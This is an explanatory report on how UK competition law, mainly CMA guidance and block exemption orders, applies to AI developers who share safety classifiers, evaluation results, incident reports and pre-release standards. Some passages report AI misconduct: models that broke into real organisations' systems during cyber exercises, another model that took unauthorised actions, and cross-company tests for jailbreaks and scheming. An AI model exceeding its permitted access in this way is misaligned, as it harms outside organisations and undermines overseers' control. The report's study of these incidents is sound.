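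One of the CMA's concerns is common costs. Companies that share a large part of their variable costs find it easier to align their prices, and if they control an important ingredient, they can raise its price to competitors. In the CMA's example of this danger, the ingredient accounts for half the variable cost of the final product and has no substitute. If running a classifier makes up 3% of the cost of answering a request, sharing it adds little to the three companies' common costs.

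The members would probably have more trouble over quality. Three models with the same classifier would refuse much the same requests, so a customer who found one too strict would gain little by switching to another. The members could reduce the problem by letting each company choose its own settings or add its own filters. That might also make the models safer, since an attacker who learned to evade one model's safeguards would not automatically evade those of the other two.

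The CMA also considers the parties' links with other competitors. In another example, two suppliers with a combined market share of 25% plan a joint plant, but one of them already shares a plant with a third supplier, which also has 25%. The new plant would link three of the market's five suppliers, which all have very similar costs, and could make collusion easier. A similar concern would arise if Birch already ran a testing service with Ash.

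### Licences between two developers

A developer may prefer to license its tool to a rival instead of producing anything jointly. *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026*, or Technology Transfer Order, has covered such licences since 1 May 2026. It applies where one company licenses know-how, patents, software copyright or database rights to another for use in producing goods or services. The CMA's *Assimilated Technology Transfer Block Exemption Review* (2025) recommended adding database rights, which could help a developer license a collection of test questions. But the licence must be for production, so permission to use the questions only for research would not qualify.

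The Technology Transfer Order covers only agreements between two undertakings. It could cover separate agreements licensing Birch's classifier to Cedar and to Dene, but not a single agreement among all three. The Order also excludes technology pools, in which several owners license their rights as a package. The law firm Steptoe's *After the EU the Technology Transfer Block Exemption Under Review* reports that the CMA proposed to address pools in guidance instead. The app developers' trade association ACT (2026) says the draft guidance would require a pool to identify the patents it licenses and not to charge for patents the licensee has already paid to use. These conditions are of limited use to developers whose safety methods are mostly unpatented.

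Competitors must pass two tests:

- Their combined share must not exceed 20% of any market for the products made with the technology.
- In the market for the technology itself, they must either have no more than 20% between them or show that at least three independent rival technologies exist.

Companies can rely on rival technologies only in place of the share limit in the technology market. A dozen competing classifiers would not help Ash license its own classifier to Dene, because the two have 33% of the market for models. Birch and Cedar, with 18% of that market, could rely on rivals if their technology were already widely used. Each rival must be a realistic alternative in its features, royalties, intended use and commercial strength. A free classifier that anyone can download might count if it works about as well, but a university prototype probably would not.

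Ash therefore cannot use the exemption to license a safety tool for use in models to any competing developer, although the largest developer may well have the best tools. This does not make its licences unlawful. The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2026) says that many technology licences may generally be considered to fall outside the prohibition. A licence that gives Dene a tool it lacked and does not otherwise restrict it is unlikely to restrict competition much. If the parties to a licence do not compete, the market share limit is 30% for each separately.

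The hardcore restrictions for competitors include fixing prices and, with some exceptions, limiting output or dividing up customers. Neither party may restrict the other's research unless this is indispensable to keep licensed know-how from reaching outsiders. Birch could perhaps stop Cedar from studying the classifier with an outside laboratory that might reveal how to evade it, but it could not stop Cedar from developing a rival classifier. Birch may ask Cedar to share any improvements. If it makes Cedar assign them or license them exclusively to Birch, that term loses its exemption. The rest of the licence also loses its exemption if a court cannot separate that term from it.

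Under the Technology Transfer Order, parties that meet the market tests when they sign but fail them later keep the exemption for three full calendar years after the year in which they fail, one year more than under the Specialisation Order. Licences that qualified under the old rules but not the new ones remain exempt until the end of April 2027. The Technology Transfer Order expires at the end of 2038.

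### When more than one order could apply

The Technology Transfer Order does not apply to licences in research or specialisation agreements that fall within the scope of the other two orders. Ash's licence of its method for recording a model's internal activity is part of the consortium's research agreement, so the Research and Development Order governs it.

It is less clear whether the Technology Transfer Order can cover a licence when the research agreement fails the conditions of the Research and Development Order. Suppose Birch and Cedar leave out the required clause on existing know-how and lose the research exemption. Their agreement is probably still within the scope of the Research and Development Order, so they would have to assess the licence individually, though they might argue that failing a condition takes the agreement outside that scope and lets the Technology Transfer Order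 apply. Each order first defines a category of agreements and then sets conditions for them, and the CMA's draft guidance likewise explains the scope of the Technology Transfer Order separately from its market-share conditions.

The final guidance may settle the point. The Department for Business and Trade's *Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026 government response* left the CMA to consider in its guidance some of the policy issues that businesses had raised. The CMA's consultation on the draft closed on 11 June 2026, and in August its consultation page, *Application of the Chapter I Prohibition* (2026), still listed publication of the updated guidance as the next step.

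## Exchanging evaluation results and incident reports

Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene want to share a database of test results and incident reports that each of them produced alone. Sharing these is neither joint research nor joint production, so the block exemptions are unlikely to cover it. The four have to consult Part 8 of the CMA's Horizontal Guidance, which covers information exchange.

The CMA accepts that many exchanges of information between competitors do not restrict competition at all, and that exchanges can help competitors learn from each other's best practices and develop better products. But competitors that know each other's plans may compete less. An exchange can also harm companies outside it if the information is strategically important and the companies taking part cover much of the market.

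### What makes information competitively sensitive

Information is competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty about how the market will operate or can influence a competitor's strategy. A company facing real competition would usually protect it. Prices are the most common example, but the CMA says information can be sensitive even if it has no direct effect on what customers pay. A plan to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore be sensitive.

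Statements about the future are more likely to be sensitive than facts about the past. The CMA treats data as safely historic if its age is several times the average length of pricing cycles or contracts in the industry. In some past cases, the European Commission treated data more than a year old as historic. AI developers replace their models quickly, so a test score may lose its commercial value within months. But a two-year record of how long Ash tested each model before release could still help Birch predict when Ash's next model will appear.

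Information about a named company is more sensitive than an industry total, but a total can reveal almost as much when the group is small. Suppose Ash tested its latest model for 30 days and learns that the group's average was 40. If the only other member is Birch, Ash can work out that Birch tested for 50. If all four developers take part, Ash learns only that the other three tested for 130 days between them, an average of about 43 each.

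Genuinely public information is unlikely to be sensitive, because competitors have already taken it into account. The CMA treats information as genuinely public only if customers and outsiders can obtain it with no more expense or effort than the companies exchanging it. The prices on a petrol station's board qualify, but a private exchange of every station's prices in real time does not, because an outsider would have to drive around constantly to collect them. Similarly, anyone can test a released model, but few customers could afford to run thousands of tests on ten models. Competitors can also reveal non-public information by commenting on public facts in confidence.

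Frequent exchanges generally carry more risk than occasional ones, because they help competitors check whether any of them has stopped coordinating. The risk also depends on the market, since collusion is easier where there are few competitors, entry is difficult, the companies are similar and demand is stable. Advanced AI has few leading developers and high entry costs, which increase the risk, but rapid and disruptive innovation reduces it because companies struggle to coordinate in a market that keeps changing.

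Vague or false information can also be sensitive. If Ash bluffed about an early launch to frighten Birch into delaying its own, the bluff could restrict competition.

### How a single disclosure can be enough

A concerted practice requires a causal link between competitors' contact and their later conduct. The CMA can usually presume this link if a business took part in the contact and stayed in the market, and the business then has to prove that it did not use what it learned.

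The Court of Appeal's *Balmoral Tanks Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2019) shows that a single meeting can be enough for an unlawful exchange of information. Four makers of steel water tanks had run a cartel since 2005. Balmoral entered the market in late 2011, and three of the four tried to recruit it. In July 2012 its managing director met two of them at a hotel, and the CMA secretly recorded the meeting. He refused to join the cartel but stayed for more than an hour discussing prices, and said he would quote between £15,000 and £17,000 for a common size of tank. Two days later Balmoral won a contract with a bid of £14,900, just below that range.

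The CMA fined Balmoral £130,000 for exchanging information, and the court upheld both the finding and the fine. The judges relied on an earlier ruling about T-Mobile Netherlands, in which the ECJ held that the number of meetings matters less than whether a meeting let competitors take account of each other's information when deciding what to do. A single meeting may be enough if they want to coordinate one change in one aspect of competition. The launch of an AI model seems to be such a change, so one telephone call about a release date could be enough.

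Balmoral's director, however, volunteered his own prices and asked a competitor for one of theirs. The authority on companies that receive information silently comes from other sources, including the CMA's *UK government bonds* (2025), a decision about traders at Citi and Morgan Stanley. Citing earlier UK tribunal rulings, the CMA states that merely receiving information is enough for a concerted practice, and that a single occasion can suffice. A concerted practice can exist even if only one company discloses information, provided that the other asks for it or at least accepts it.

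That decision was one of five, each about a different pair of banks. Between 2009 and 2013, individual traders used private one-to-one chatrooms to share information about the pricing of UK government bonds. The number of dates on which they did so ranged from three, for Citi and Morgan Stanley, to 41, for Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada. The CMA found a restriction by object in every case and imposed fines totalling £104.46 million:

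| Bank | Fine |
|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Canada | £34.2 million |
| Morgan Stanley | £29.7 million |
| HSBC | £23.4 million |
| Citi | £17.16 million |
| Deutsche Bank | None, because it reported the conduct |

The four banks that paid had settled, so no court tested the CMA's reasoning. Both cases also concerned prices, which are far more obviously sensitive than most safety information. Even so, each bank was liable because of messages from just one or two of its traders. A safety researcher who chats with a friend at a rival laboratory could expose an AI developer to liability in the same way.

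Under the CMA's guidance, a recipient can avoid liability by publicly distancing itself from the disclosure, for example by replying that it does not wish to receive such information, or by reporting it to the authorities. The presumption that a recipient used the information applies only if it knew what the message contained. Sending an email does not by itself prove that anyone read it, though other evidence may suggest that they did. Someone who hears the information in a meeting cannot claim not to have known it. If Ash's head of safety mentioned on a call that its next model would launch in three weeks, and Birch's representative said nothing, the CMA could presume that Birch used the date.

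### Sorting AI safety information

None of the examples in Part 8 involves AI, so the classification below is an inference from the CMA's general tests. It assumes that leading developers exchange information privately and can see whose information they are reading.

| Information | When the exchange becomes risky | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Attack methods and fixes | A fix reveals features of a future product, or rivals agree not to build a better one | The attack and the details needed to stop it |
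| Threat intelligence | Rivals reveal their customers or agree whom to refuse | Details that identify the attacker, with each company deciding its own response |
| Past incidents | The report covers current customers or changes to a launch | Causes and remedies only |
| Evaluation methods | Rivals reveal which tests will decide a launch, or agree to run no others | A description of the test, separate from any product |
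| Scores of released models | Rivals add plans for improvement | Publication to everyone |
| Scores of unreleased models | From the start | A report to an independent tester, shared after release |
| Training compute | The figures are current or planned | Old totals for the whole industry |
| Safety spending | The figures are current or planned | Old figures that a third party has made anonymous |
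| Release dates | From the start | No exchange; a firm announcement to customers |

Sharing a method of attack is low risk because it reveals little about how the affected developer will compete. Knowing the wording that tricks Birch's model into explaining how to make a poison does not help Ash set its prices. The main danger is that discussion moves from the weakness to plans for the product. If Birch says it will not fix the weakness until it replaces the model in May, it discloses when the new model will launch.

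The CMA's counterfeiting example is a close parallel to sharing threat intelligence. A brand owner finds someone selling fake goods through social media accounts, and asks a platform to remove them and pass the seller's details, such as a name and an email or IP address, to other platforms. The CMA does not consider this a restriction by object, because the aim is to stop counterfeits, and it thinks the details are unlikely to be competitively sensitive. Any sensitive information must be limited to what is objectively necessary to identify the seller. By the same reasoning, developers could share details of a criminal group's accounts and methods. A joint decision to refuse a customer goes further than the CMA's example, so each developer should decide for itself whether to block an account. Data protection law also applies to names and addresses.

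An incident often affects what a company does next, and sharing those plans with rivals is riskier than describing the incident. A report that Cedar's model deleted a customer's files, with the cause and the repair, should be safe to share. If the report adds that Cedar has stopped selling to hospitals until the autumn, its rivals learn where they can expect less competition.

Sharing evaluation methods and the scores of released models resembles another of the CMA's examples, in which competitors lobbying against stricter regulation exchange facts about the regulated features of their existing products. This is lawful as long as the facts are historic and do not reveal strategy. If the companies discuss future products, they may come to understand that none of them will do better than the law requires, and the CMA would treat that as a restriction by object. Developers could therefore explain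 how they measured deception in last year's models, but they should not discuss how low a score each would accept in its next model.

An exchange of information is a restriction by object if the information is competitively sensitive and can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way the companies will change their conduct. The CMA lists exchanges that courts and authorities have put in this category, including those of commercial strategy, current and future production capacity, and elements of a potential entrant's launch plans. Swapping release dates is very close to swapping launch plans. The scores of an unreleased model are nearly as revealing, because they show rivals how good the model will be and suggest how soon it will be ready.

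A developer may still have an urgent reason to share a finding about an unreleased model. If Cedar discovers that its model can help design a biological weapon, other developers need to know what to test for. Cedar could describe the ability and the test that exposed it without giving the model's scores, size or stage of development. Its rivals would still learn that Cedar has such a model, but Cedar could defend that disclosure as necessary for the warning.

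Training compute, the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model, resembles production capacity. The CMA regards current information about spare capacity as especially likely to reveal what a company will do next. If Dene says that half its chips will be idle until June, Ash can infer that Dene is not training a large model.

The CMA's benchmarking example concerns costs, which include safety spending. Three companies with 80% of a stable, concentrated market regularly exchange a large part of their individual variable costs so that each can judge its own efficiency. They cannot deduce each other's prices, and the exchange is not a restriction by object. The CMA still expects it to restrict competition by effect, and to fail the test for exemption because a third party could have turned the figures into an anonymous ranking. In such a market, even aggregated figures might help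 the companies collude. The consortium is in a less serious position because its share is 51% and its market changes faster, but it too could use an anonymous ranking.

### Safeguards for a private exchange

The CMA encourages companies that exchange information to restrict who can see it and how they use it. The consortium could apply both restrictions to its database.

1. The members decide what the database is for and which facts it needs. A database for preventing repeated failures needs the cause of each one, but not the revenue lost.
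2. They appoint a trustee, an independent third party that receives and checks the reports under strict confidentiality. The CMA suggests a trustee where a regulation requires companies to share data to reduce animal testing, and a developer's duplicated safety tests are a similar waste.
3. The trustee removes names and other identifying details, and combines figures where a total is enough. Each member sees only its own raw entries and the combined results.
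4. The trustee holds back anything that is still sensitive, such as the scores of a new model, until it is public or out of date.
5. Each member sends the results to a clean team, a small group bound by confidentiality that takes no part in the company's commercial operations.
6. Before each meeting the members check the agenda, ideally with a competition lawyer, and keep to it. They circulate accurate minutes soon afterwards, so that anyone who notices an improper disclosure can object quickly.
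7. If someone discloses sensitive information, the others say at once that they cannot discuss it and ask to change the subject. If the discussion continues, they leave in a way that makes the reason obvious, and make sure that the minutes or their own notes record it.

An objection counts only if the other participants understand it. Balmoral's director made clear that he would not join the cartel but kept talking about prices, so his competitors had no reason to think he objected to discussing them.

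Delaying or aggregating information can conflict with the purpose of a safety exchange. A warning about a weakness that criminals are already using is of little value three months later, and an average of several attacks would not help anyone repair a model. The trustee could send details of the attack and the repair to every member the same day, but withhold the affected company's name, customers and plans.

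Clean teams are also harder to arrange in AI than in many industries. The people who understand a safety finding often help train the next model, and at a small developer they may help decide when to release it. The CMA's definition of a clean team excludes people involved in commercial operations but does not mention researchers. A researcher who only investigates attacks could reasonably belong to a clean team, but a head of safety who votes on every launch probably could not.

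### When the intermediary carries the collusion

An exchange can be unlawful even if it goes through an intermediary. The CMA describes "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which a common supplier, customer, trade association or online platform passes sensitive information between competitors. The competitors and the intermediary can all be liable, even if the intermediary does not operate in the affected market. The ECJ confirmed this in 2015 in a case about AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped to run cartels.

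Suppose Ash tells an outside testing company when its next model will be ready, so that the company can reserve staff. That is an ordinary commercial reason for the disclosure. If the tester then passes the date to Birch, the liability of each depends on what it knew and intended:

- Ash is liable if it intended the tester to inform Birch, or expressly or tacitly agreed to that. It is also liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the tester would pass on the date for an anti-competitive purpose and accepted the risk.
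- Birch is liable if it knew of the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute to it. Once it has read the message, the CMA can presume that it used the date unless Birch distances itself or reports the contact.
- The tester is liable if it intended to help the developers' common aim, and either knew of their conduct or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

The CMA's warnings also cover shared software, although its examples concern prices. If a testing platform let every developer see the queue of models awaiting evaluation, each could work out roughly when the others planned to launch. The operator could prevent this by showing each developer only its own place in the queue. A tester that serves several developers should also give each one a separate team, or at least forbid its staff to discuss one developer's plans with another.

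### Reporting to the AI Security Institute and publishing to everyone

A report to the government's AI Security Institute differs from a message to a rival because the Institute does not sell models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for practical reasons. Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions, while incident reporting usually runs only from a company to an authority, after an event that meets defined criteria.

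If Ash sends the Institute the scores of an unreleased model and the Institute keeps them confidential, no information passes between competitors. But if Ash expects the Institute to send the scores to Birch, Ash and Birch could be exchanging information indirectly under the CMA's reasoning about intermediaries. The Institute's encouragement would not protect them unless UK law required the exchange. The Institute could avoid this problem by issuing a general warning about a dangerous ability without identifying the developer or its unreleased model.

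Publishing a finding gives customers and developers outside a private group the same information that rivals inside it receive. Customers can then compare the safety of different models, and the outside developers are not put at a disadvantage. But some attack methods are too dangerous to publish, so publication cannot replace every confidential exchange.

Companies can also collude through public statements. In one of the CMA's examples, the head of a large producer tells investors that the industry needs a price increase and that she would follow any competitor that announced one. The CMA regards this as a possible invitation to collude, which could lead to a concerted practice if competitors respond. It advises companies against announcing strategic steps that depend on what competitors do. A developer that publicly promised to delay its next model if its rivals did the same would take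 this risk. Announcing a definite launch date is easier to defend because customers can plan around it.

Even publishing safety budgets might raise competition concerns if done regularly. The CMA warns that where there are few competitors and entry is difficult, companies that continuously publicise information of no apparent benefit to consumers may be infringing the prohibition, unless there is another plausible explanation. Its examples of such information include research costs and the cost of adapting to regulation. A developer has such an explanation if it reports its annual safety spending to show customers and investors that it takes safety seriously, but monthly figures would be harder to justify.

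### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as the methods and identities of people trying to gain unauthorised access to models; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

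Companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including evaluations, safeguards, incident response and safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It also states that the Forum's legal and technical systems ensure compliance with antitrust law. That is the Forum's own assessment, and the CMA has not published one.

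Most of this seems low risk under UK law. Information about vulnerabilities and threats is close to the CMA's counterfeiting example, and the CMA recommends measures like the narrow scope and limits on use. Information about capabilities needs more care, because the Forum's announcement refers to "capability advances", and the newest advances are often in unreleased models. An alert that models can now plan a certain cyberattack would usually be defensible, but if a member said that its next model could do so, and gave scores and dates, it would reveal its plans.

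Limits on use are also imperfect, because a researcher who learns that a rival's next model is unusually capable cannot forget it when discussing the launch of their own. The Frontier Model Forum says it brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions to the risks. These are the right people to repair a weakness, but they are not necessarily clean teams in the CMA's sense. Members would be at less legal risk if the rules also kept sensitive information away from anyone who decides on products and releases.

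The agreement is open only to the Forum's members, which could put other developers at a disadvantage. The CMA gives the example of a database of customers' financial records. Lenders that share such a database can judge risk better, which may benefit consumers and help new companies enter. But competitors suffer if the database covers much of the market and its members deny or delay their access. Fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory conditions of access can solve the problem. In an example about medical product shortages, the CMA suggests that an industry association could ease the same concern by opening its data sharing to every manufacturer of the product, including non-members.

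A developer outside the Forum might spend weeks finding attacks that the six already know how to stop, and could lose customers. The Forum has said it will try extending the exchange to non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would reduce the concern about exclusion and probably make AI safer. The Forum could still refuse a company with poor security, provided it applied the same published security test to everyone.

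### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both already on sale, through the kind of public interface customers use. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the tests could work. The tests covered matters such as jailbreaks, false statements, scheming and whether a model followed its instructions when users tried to make it break them. Both companies published their results in August.

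On these facts the exercise looks like one of the safest forms of exchange, because the models were on the market and publication gave the results to customers and other developers too. VentureBeat reported that the companies hoped the greater transparency would help businesses choose suitable models. The findings were detailed enough for that. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for false statements, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more errors, and a customer could reasonably prefer either.

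The relaxed safeguards gave the companies access that ordinary customers did not have. This matters less because they published their findings, though a small developer might still complain if the two largest developers offered such access only to each other.

A similar project could go wrong if researchers discuss unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before publishing the cross-evaluation results, and later said it improved on several of the weaknesses under discussion. If its researchers had told Anthropic in July that a new model would correct those weaknesses within weeks, they would have disclosed information about a future product and its timing. Nothing in the published account suggests that they did. Companies planning another cross-evaluation could tell their researchers to discuss only the models being tested and to answer questions about later models by referring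 to public announcements.

### Anthropic's test-environment incidents

OpenAI announced that, during testing, several of its models had gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and on 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been attacking fictional companies in cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

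*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the tests involved an outside partner, Irregular, and that one of the models was an internal research model not intended for general release. By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four to Irregular's misconfiguration.

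OpenAI's announcement led a competitor to find its own failures without any private exchange. Anthropic's reports could help other companies do the same. The most important facts for safety are the faulty connection, the wording of the instructions and the models' behaviour. These facts concern the past and reveal little about Anthropic's commercial plans. The existence of an unreleased research model would normally be more sensitive, but it is less so here because Anthropic did not intend to sell the model.

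Suppose Anthropic had instead phoned OpenAI on the day it discovered the incidents. A warning to check whether test machines were connected to the internet would have been easy to defend, particularly if other developers were using the same partner and might have the same fault. The call would have become risky under competition law if the two had discussed how long each would suspend testing, or whether the problem would delay a launch. Irregular could also have warned any other clients about the fault without saying which of Anthropic's models were involved.

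For the investigation that followed, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and to let the staff share confidential information. Like a trustee, METR can examine sensitive material and publish conclusions that omit it, as long as it does not pass one developer's plans to another.

The AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Because the Institute does not compete with Anthropic, it could disclose a failure in its own tests without exchanging information with a rival. It would need to be more careful if it privately gave several developers the test results for each other's unreleased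 models.

### Assessing the consortium's database

Part 8 ends with indicative self-assessment steps. The CMA warns that companies must still analyse each exchange individually, even after making the information less sensitive or restricting its use. The principles of Part 8 lead the consortium to these questions about its database.

1. Are competitors exchanging the information, directly or through someone else? They are, because all four sell models and would use the database to learn from one another.
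2. Does UK law require the exchange? It does not, so the exclusion for legal duties is unavailable.
3. Is any of the information competitively sensitive? Reports of repaired weaknesses and past incidents mostly are not. The scores of unreleased models are, and so is a field in the draft form that asks when the developer expects to release the model.
4. Could the exchange remove uncertainty about what the members will do next? With the release field it could, and the CMA might treat it as a restriction by object. The members delete the field and agree to enter scores only after release.
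5. Could what remains still harm competition by its effects? The CMA has no fixed threshold but says that the members generally need a sufficiently large share of the market, and 51% may well be enough. They should compare the market with what it would be like if they exchanged nothing.
6. Does the database need information about individual companies? A trustee can remove the names from most incident reports. With only four members, Ash might still recognise a report about an unusual product, so the trustee should remove identifying details as well.
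7. Can other developers take part? If the database helps its members make safer models that customers prefer, the consortium should admit any developer that meets published security conditions.

Suppose Birch's engineer then mentions in the comment box of an incident report that the repair will appear in a new model on 14 March. The trustee should delete the comment before anyone else sees it. If it has already reached Ash, Ash should reply that it does not want such information, ask the trustee to delete the comment and keep a record of the objection. Ash should also keep the date from anyone who plans Ash's launches, because the objection will be unconvincing if Ash announces a new model for 13 March.

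## Industry safety standards

The consortium's remaining plan is a common standard for the tests a model should pass before release. A standard makes competing products alike in some respect, which can help customers compare them but can also remove a reason for companies to compete. The CMA covers standards in Part 9 of its Horizontal Guidance.

Part 9 of the CMA's Horizontal Guidance applies to agreements whose main aim is to define technical or quality requirements that products, services, processes or methods may meet. No official standards body has to be involved, so four developers who write a test together are setting a standard. Part 9 does not cover technical standards that a public body produces when exercising its public powers.

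The CMA generally views standards favourably because they can lower costs, maintain quality and security, and give customers information. A bank choosing between two AI models, for example, learns little about their honesty if each developer measures deception differently. The CMA also considers that a standard cannot have restrictive effects if nobody involved has market power, and is very unlikely to have them where several voluntary standards compete effectively.

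### How a standard can harm competition

Competitors who meet to write a standard may weaken competition on price or output. The rules on information exchange apply to any data they share while drafting, and they must also keep prices out of the standard. If the four agreed to recover the cost of testing through the same "safety charge" on every customer's bill, they would be fixing prices.

A standard can also shut out other technologies. Companies drafting it can consider several methods, but once they have chosen one, the others may be hard to sell. If the standard requires every model to have a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, developers have less reason to pursue another approach, such as removing dangerous knowledge during training, even if it might work better. The harm is greater if developers must use only the chosen method.

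Finally, some companies may be unable to use the standard because its owners keep the specification secret, charge too much for it or offer it on discriminatory terms. This matters most when customers will buy only products that comply.

A standard restricts competition by object if it is part of a wider plan to exclude competitors. The CMA's example is a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and pressures outsiders not to sell products that don't meet it. The consortium would come close to this if it asked cloud companies to stop hosting any model that had not passed its test.

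### The conditions for a safe standard

The CMA describes a "soft safe harbour" for standards. An agreement that meets its conditions will normally fall outside the Chapter I prohibition, and the parties will not normally need to assess it further. There is no market-share limit, so the consortium can use the safe harbour despite its 51% share. The conditions are:

1. **Open participation.** All competitors in the affected markets can take part at every stage, including the preparatory work. The rules for allocating votes are objective and do not discriminate.
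2. **A transparent procedure.** Interested parties can find out in good time about planned, current and finished work.
3. **No duty to comply.** Nobody who helps to write the standard has to follow it.
4. **Access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms**, usually shortened to FRAND. Anyone who wants to apply the standard can obtain the specification and any intellectual property they need.

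A common pre-release test can meet all of these. The consortium would invite the developers that hold the other 49% of the market, announce its meetings and drafts, publish the final test free of charge, and let each company decide whether to use it.

The fourth condition is more demanding if the test relies on someone's patent. Suppose the test requires a way of recording a model's internal activity that Ash has patented. Before the group adopts the standard, Ash must promise irrevocably and in writing to license the patent to anyone on FRAND terms, which can include licensing it for free. Participants must also make reasonable efforts to disclose patents that might be essential. This prevents a "patent ambush", in which a company hides its patent until the others depend on the standard and then demands payment.

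### Standards that miss a condition

The CMA does not presume that a standard outside the safe harbour restricts competition. The parties have to assess its likely effects, including how much of the market will use it and whether members are still free to develop alternatives. A high market share does not necessarily mean that the standard restricts competition, because standards often work better when more of the industry adopts them. A standard for a minor feature is less likely to cause concern than one that determines most of the product.

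The consortium might prefer to write its test without outsiders, since four companies can agree faster than fifteen. The CMA considers that excluding companies from the drafting is likely to restrict competition, with three exceptions:

- Several standards or standards bodies compete with one another.
- The group could not have adopted the standard, or probably would not have, with wider participation.
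- The restriction is temporary and meant to speed up the work, and all competitors can take part at major milestones.

The last exception suits AI safety. Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene could spend three months on a first draft and then open the work to every developer before settling the pass mark. Consulting outsiders and keeping them informed would also reduce the concern, even if they had no vote.

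Publishing the finished standard does not fully make up for a closed drafting process. In its *X/Open Group* decision, the European Commission considered a group of computer companies that planned to publish their standards but restricted membership. Outsiders could not influence the standards or gain the know-how that members acquired, and members could begin using a standard before the group had adopted it. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition but exempted it, partly because the group was willing to release its results quickly. It also accepted that the group could not have functioned if any willing company had a right to join.

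A standard that only members may use is harder to defend. Developers have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, because a model trained on them could pass without being safe. Outsiders could still use the test if the consortium published what it measures, how it is scored and what counts as a pass, and gave the questions to an independent tester that serves every developer on the same terms. This would probably provide effective access, although the CMA has not considered a standard with secret contents.

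### A safety standard that a competitor cannot satisfy

In one of the CMA's examples, most of an industry has helped to write a widely used safety standard. A new entrant's product works differently but performs equally well, as the standards body's own technical committee recognises. The body nevertheless drafts the specifications, without objective justification, so that the product cannot comply. The CMA expects this standard to restrict competition and thinks it unlikely to qualify for exemption.

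Suppose a fifth developer, Elm, has 1% of the market and releases open-weight models, which customers download and run on their own computers. The consortium's standard requires a developer to screen every request on its own servers. Elm cannot do this, because it never sees its customers' requests. Instead, it has trained its model without the information needed to plan an attack.

If Elm's model resists misuse as well as the others do, the consortium is in much the same position as the standards body in the CMA's example, because it has required a particular method of preventing misuse when another achieves the same result. The requirement would seriously harm Elm if hospitals and banks bought only models that met the standard.

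However, the consortium may have an objective justification. Anyone who downloads Elm's model can train it further, which might restore the missing information, and Elm cannot recall the copies. If a competent attacker could restore it cheaply, the model would not perform equally well, and the standard could reasonably treat it differently.

The safest course is to specify the result. For a model to pass, a team of experts with a week and £50,000 of computing power could be required to fail to get useful help from it with an attack. The team would try to get past the filters on Ash's model and would retrain Elm's. Both developers could pass, and if Elm failed, it would be because the test had demonstrated a weakness in its model. The consortium should also invite Elm to help write the test, since Elm is best placed to identify requirements that needlessly exclude open-weight models.

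### Certification marks

Developers that pass could display a certification mark, so that customers could learn about a model's safety without reading a technical report. But a mark raises a further competition issue, because testing and certification are usually a separate market from the products.

If the consortium gave one company the exclusive right to certify models, it would go beyond defining the standard and might restrict competition among testers. The CMA accepts that exclusivity can be justified for a time, for example to let the tester recover substantial start-up costs. The agreement should then contain safeguards, including a reasonable fee proportionate to the cost of testing. A £2 million fee for a test that costs £200,000 to run would be difficult to defend and would burden Elm far more than Ash.

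The consortium should also be careful about what it requires certified companies to do. In a case about Dutch crane-hire firms, certified firms could not subcontract work to uncertified ones. The European Commission said such a ban might arguably have no restrictive effect if the certification system were completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. A rule that certified AI developers may use only certified suppliers would need similar protections, such as accepting suppliers that have passed an equally demanding test elsewhere.

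### A minimum that companies may exceed

The difference between a minimum standard and a ceiling that companies agree not to exceed was central to the European Commission's 2021 decision against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group.

The carmakers held regular technical meetings about systems that remove harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into it. From June 2009 to October 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged commercially sensitive information about all three.

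Such an agreement can limit exhaust cleaning without mentioning it. If a 16-litre tank must last 16,000 km, the car can use an average of one litre per 1,000 km. A manufacturer that used 1.5 litres per 1,000 km to clean the exhaust more thoroughly would empty the tank after about 10,700 km, so it would have to depart from the agreed tank size or range.

Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief, as saying that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler indicated to one another that "none of them would aim at cleaning above the minimum standard". The Commission found a restriction of competition by object that limited technical development. It fined Volkswagen €502,362,000 and BMW €372,827,000, according to EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a business chamber's copy of the Commission's press release. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million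 because it had reported the cartel.

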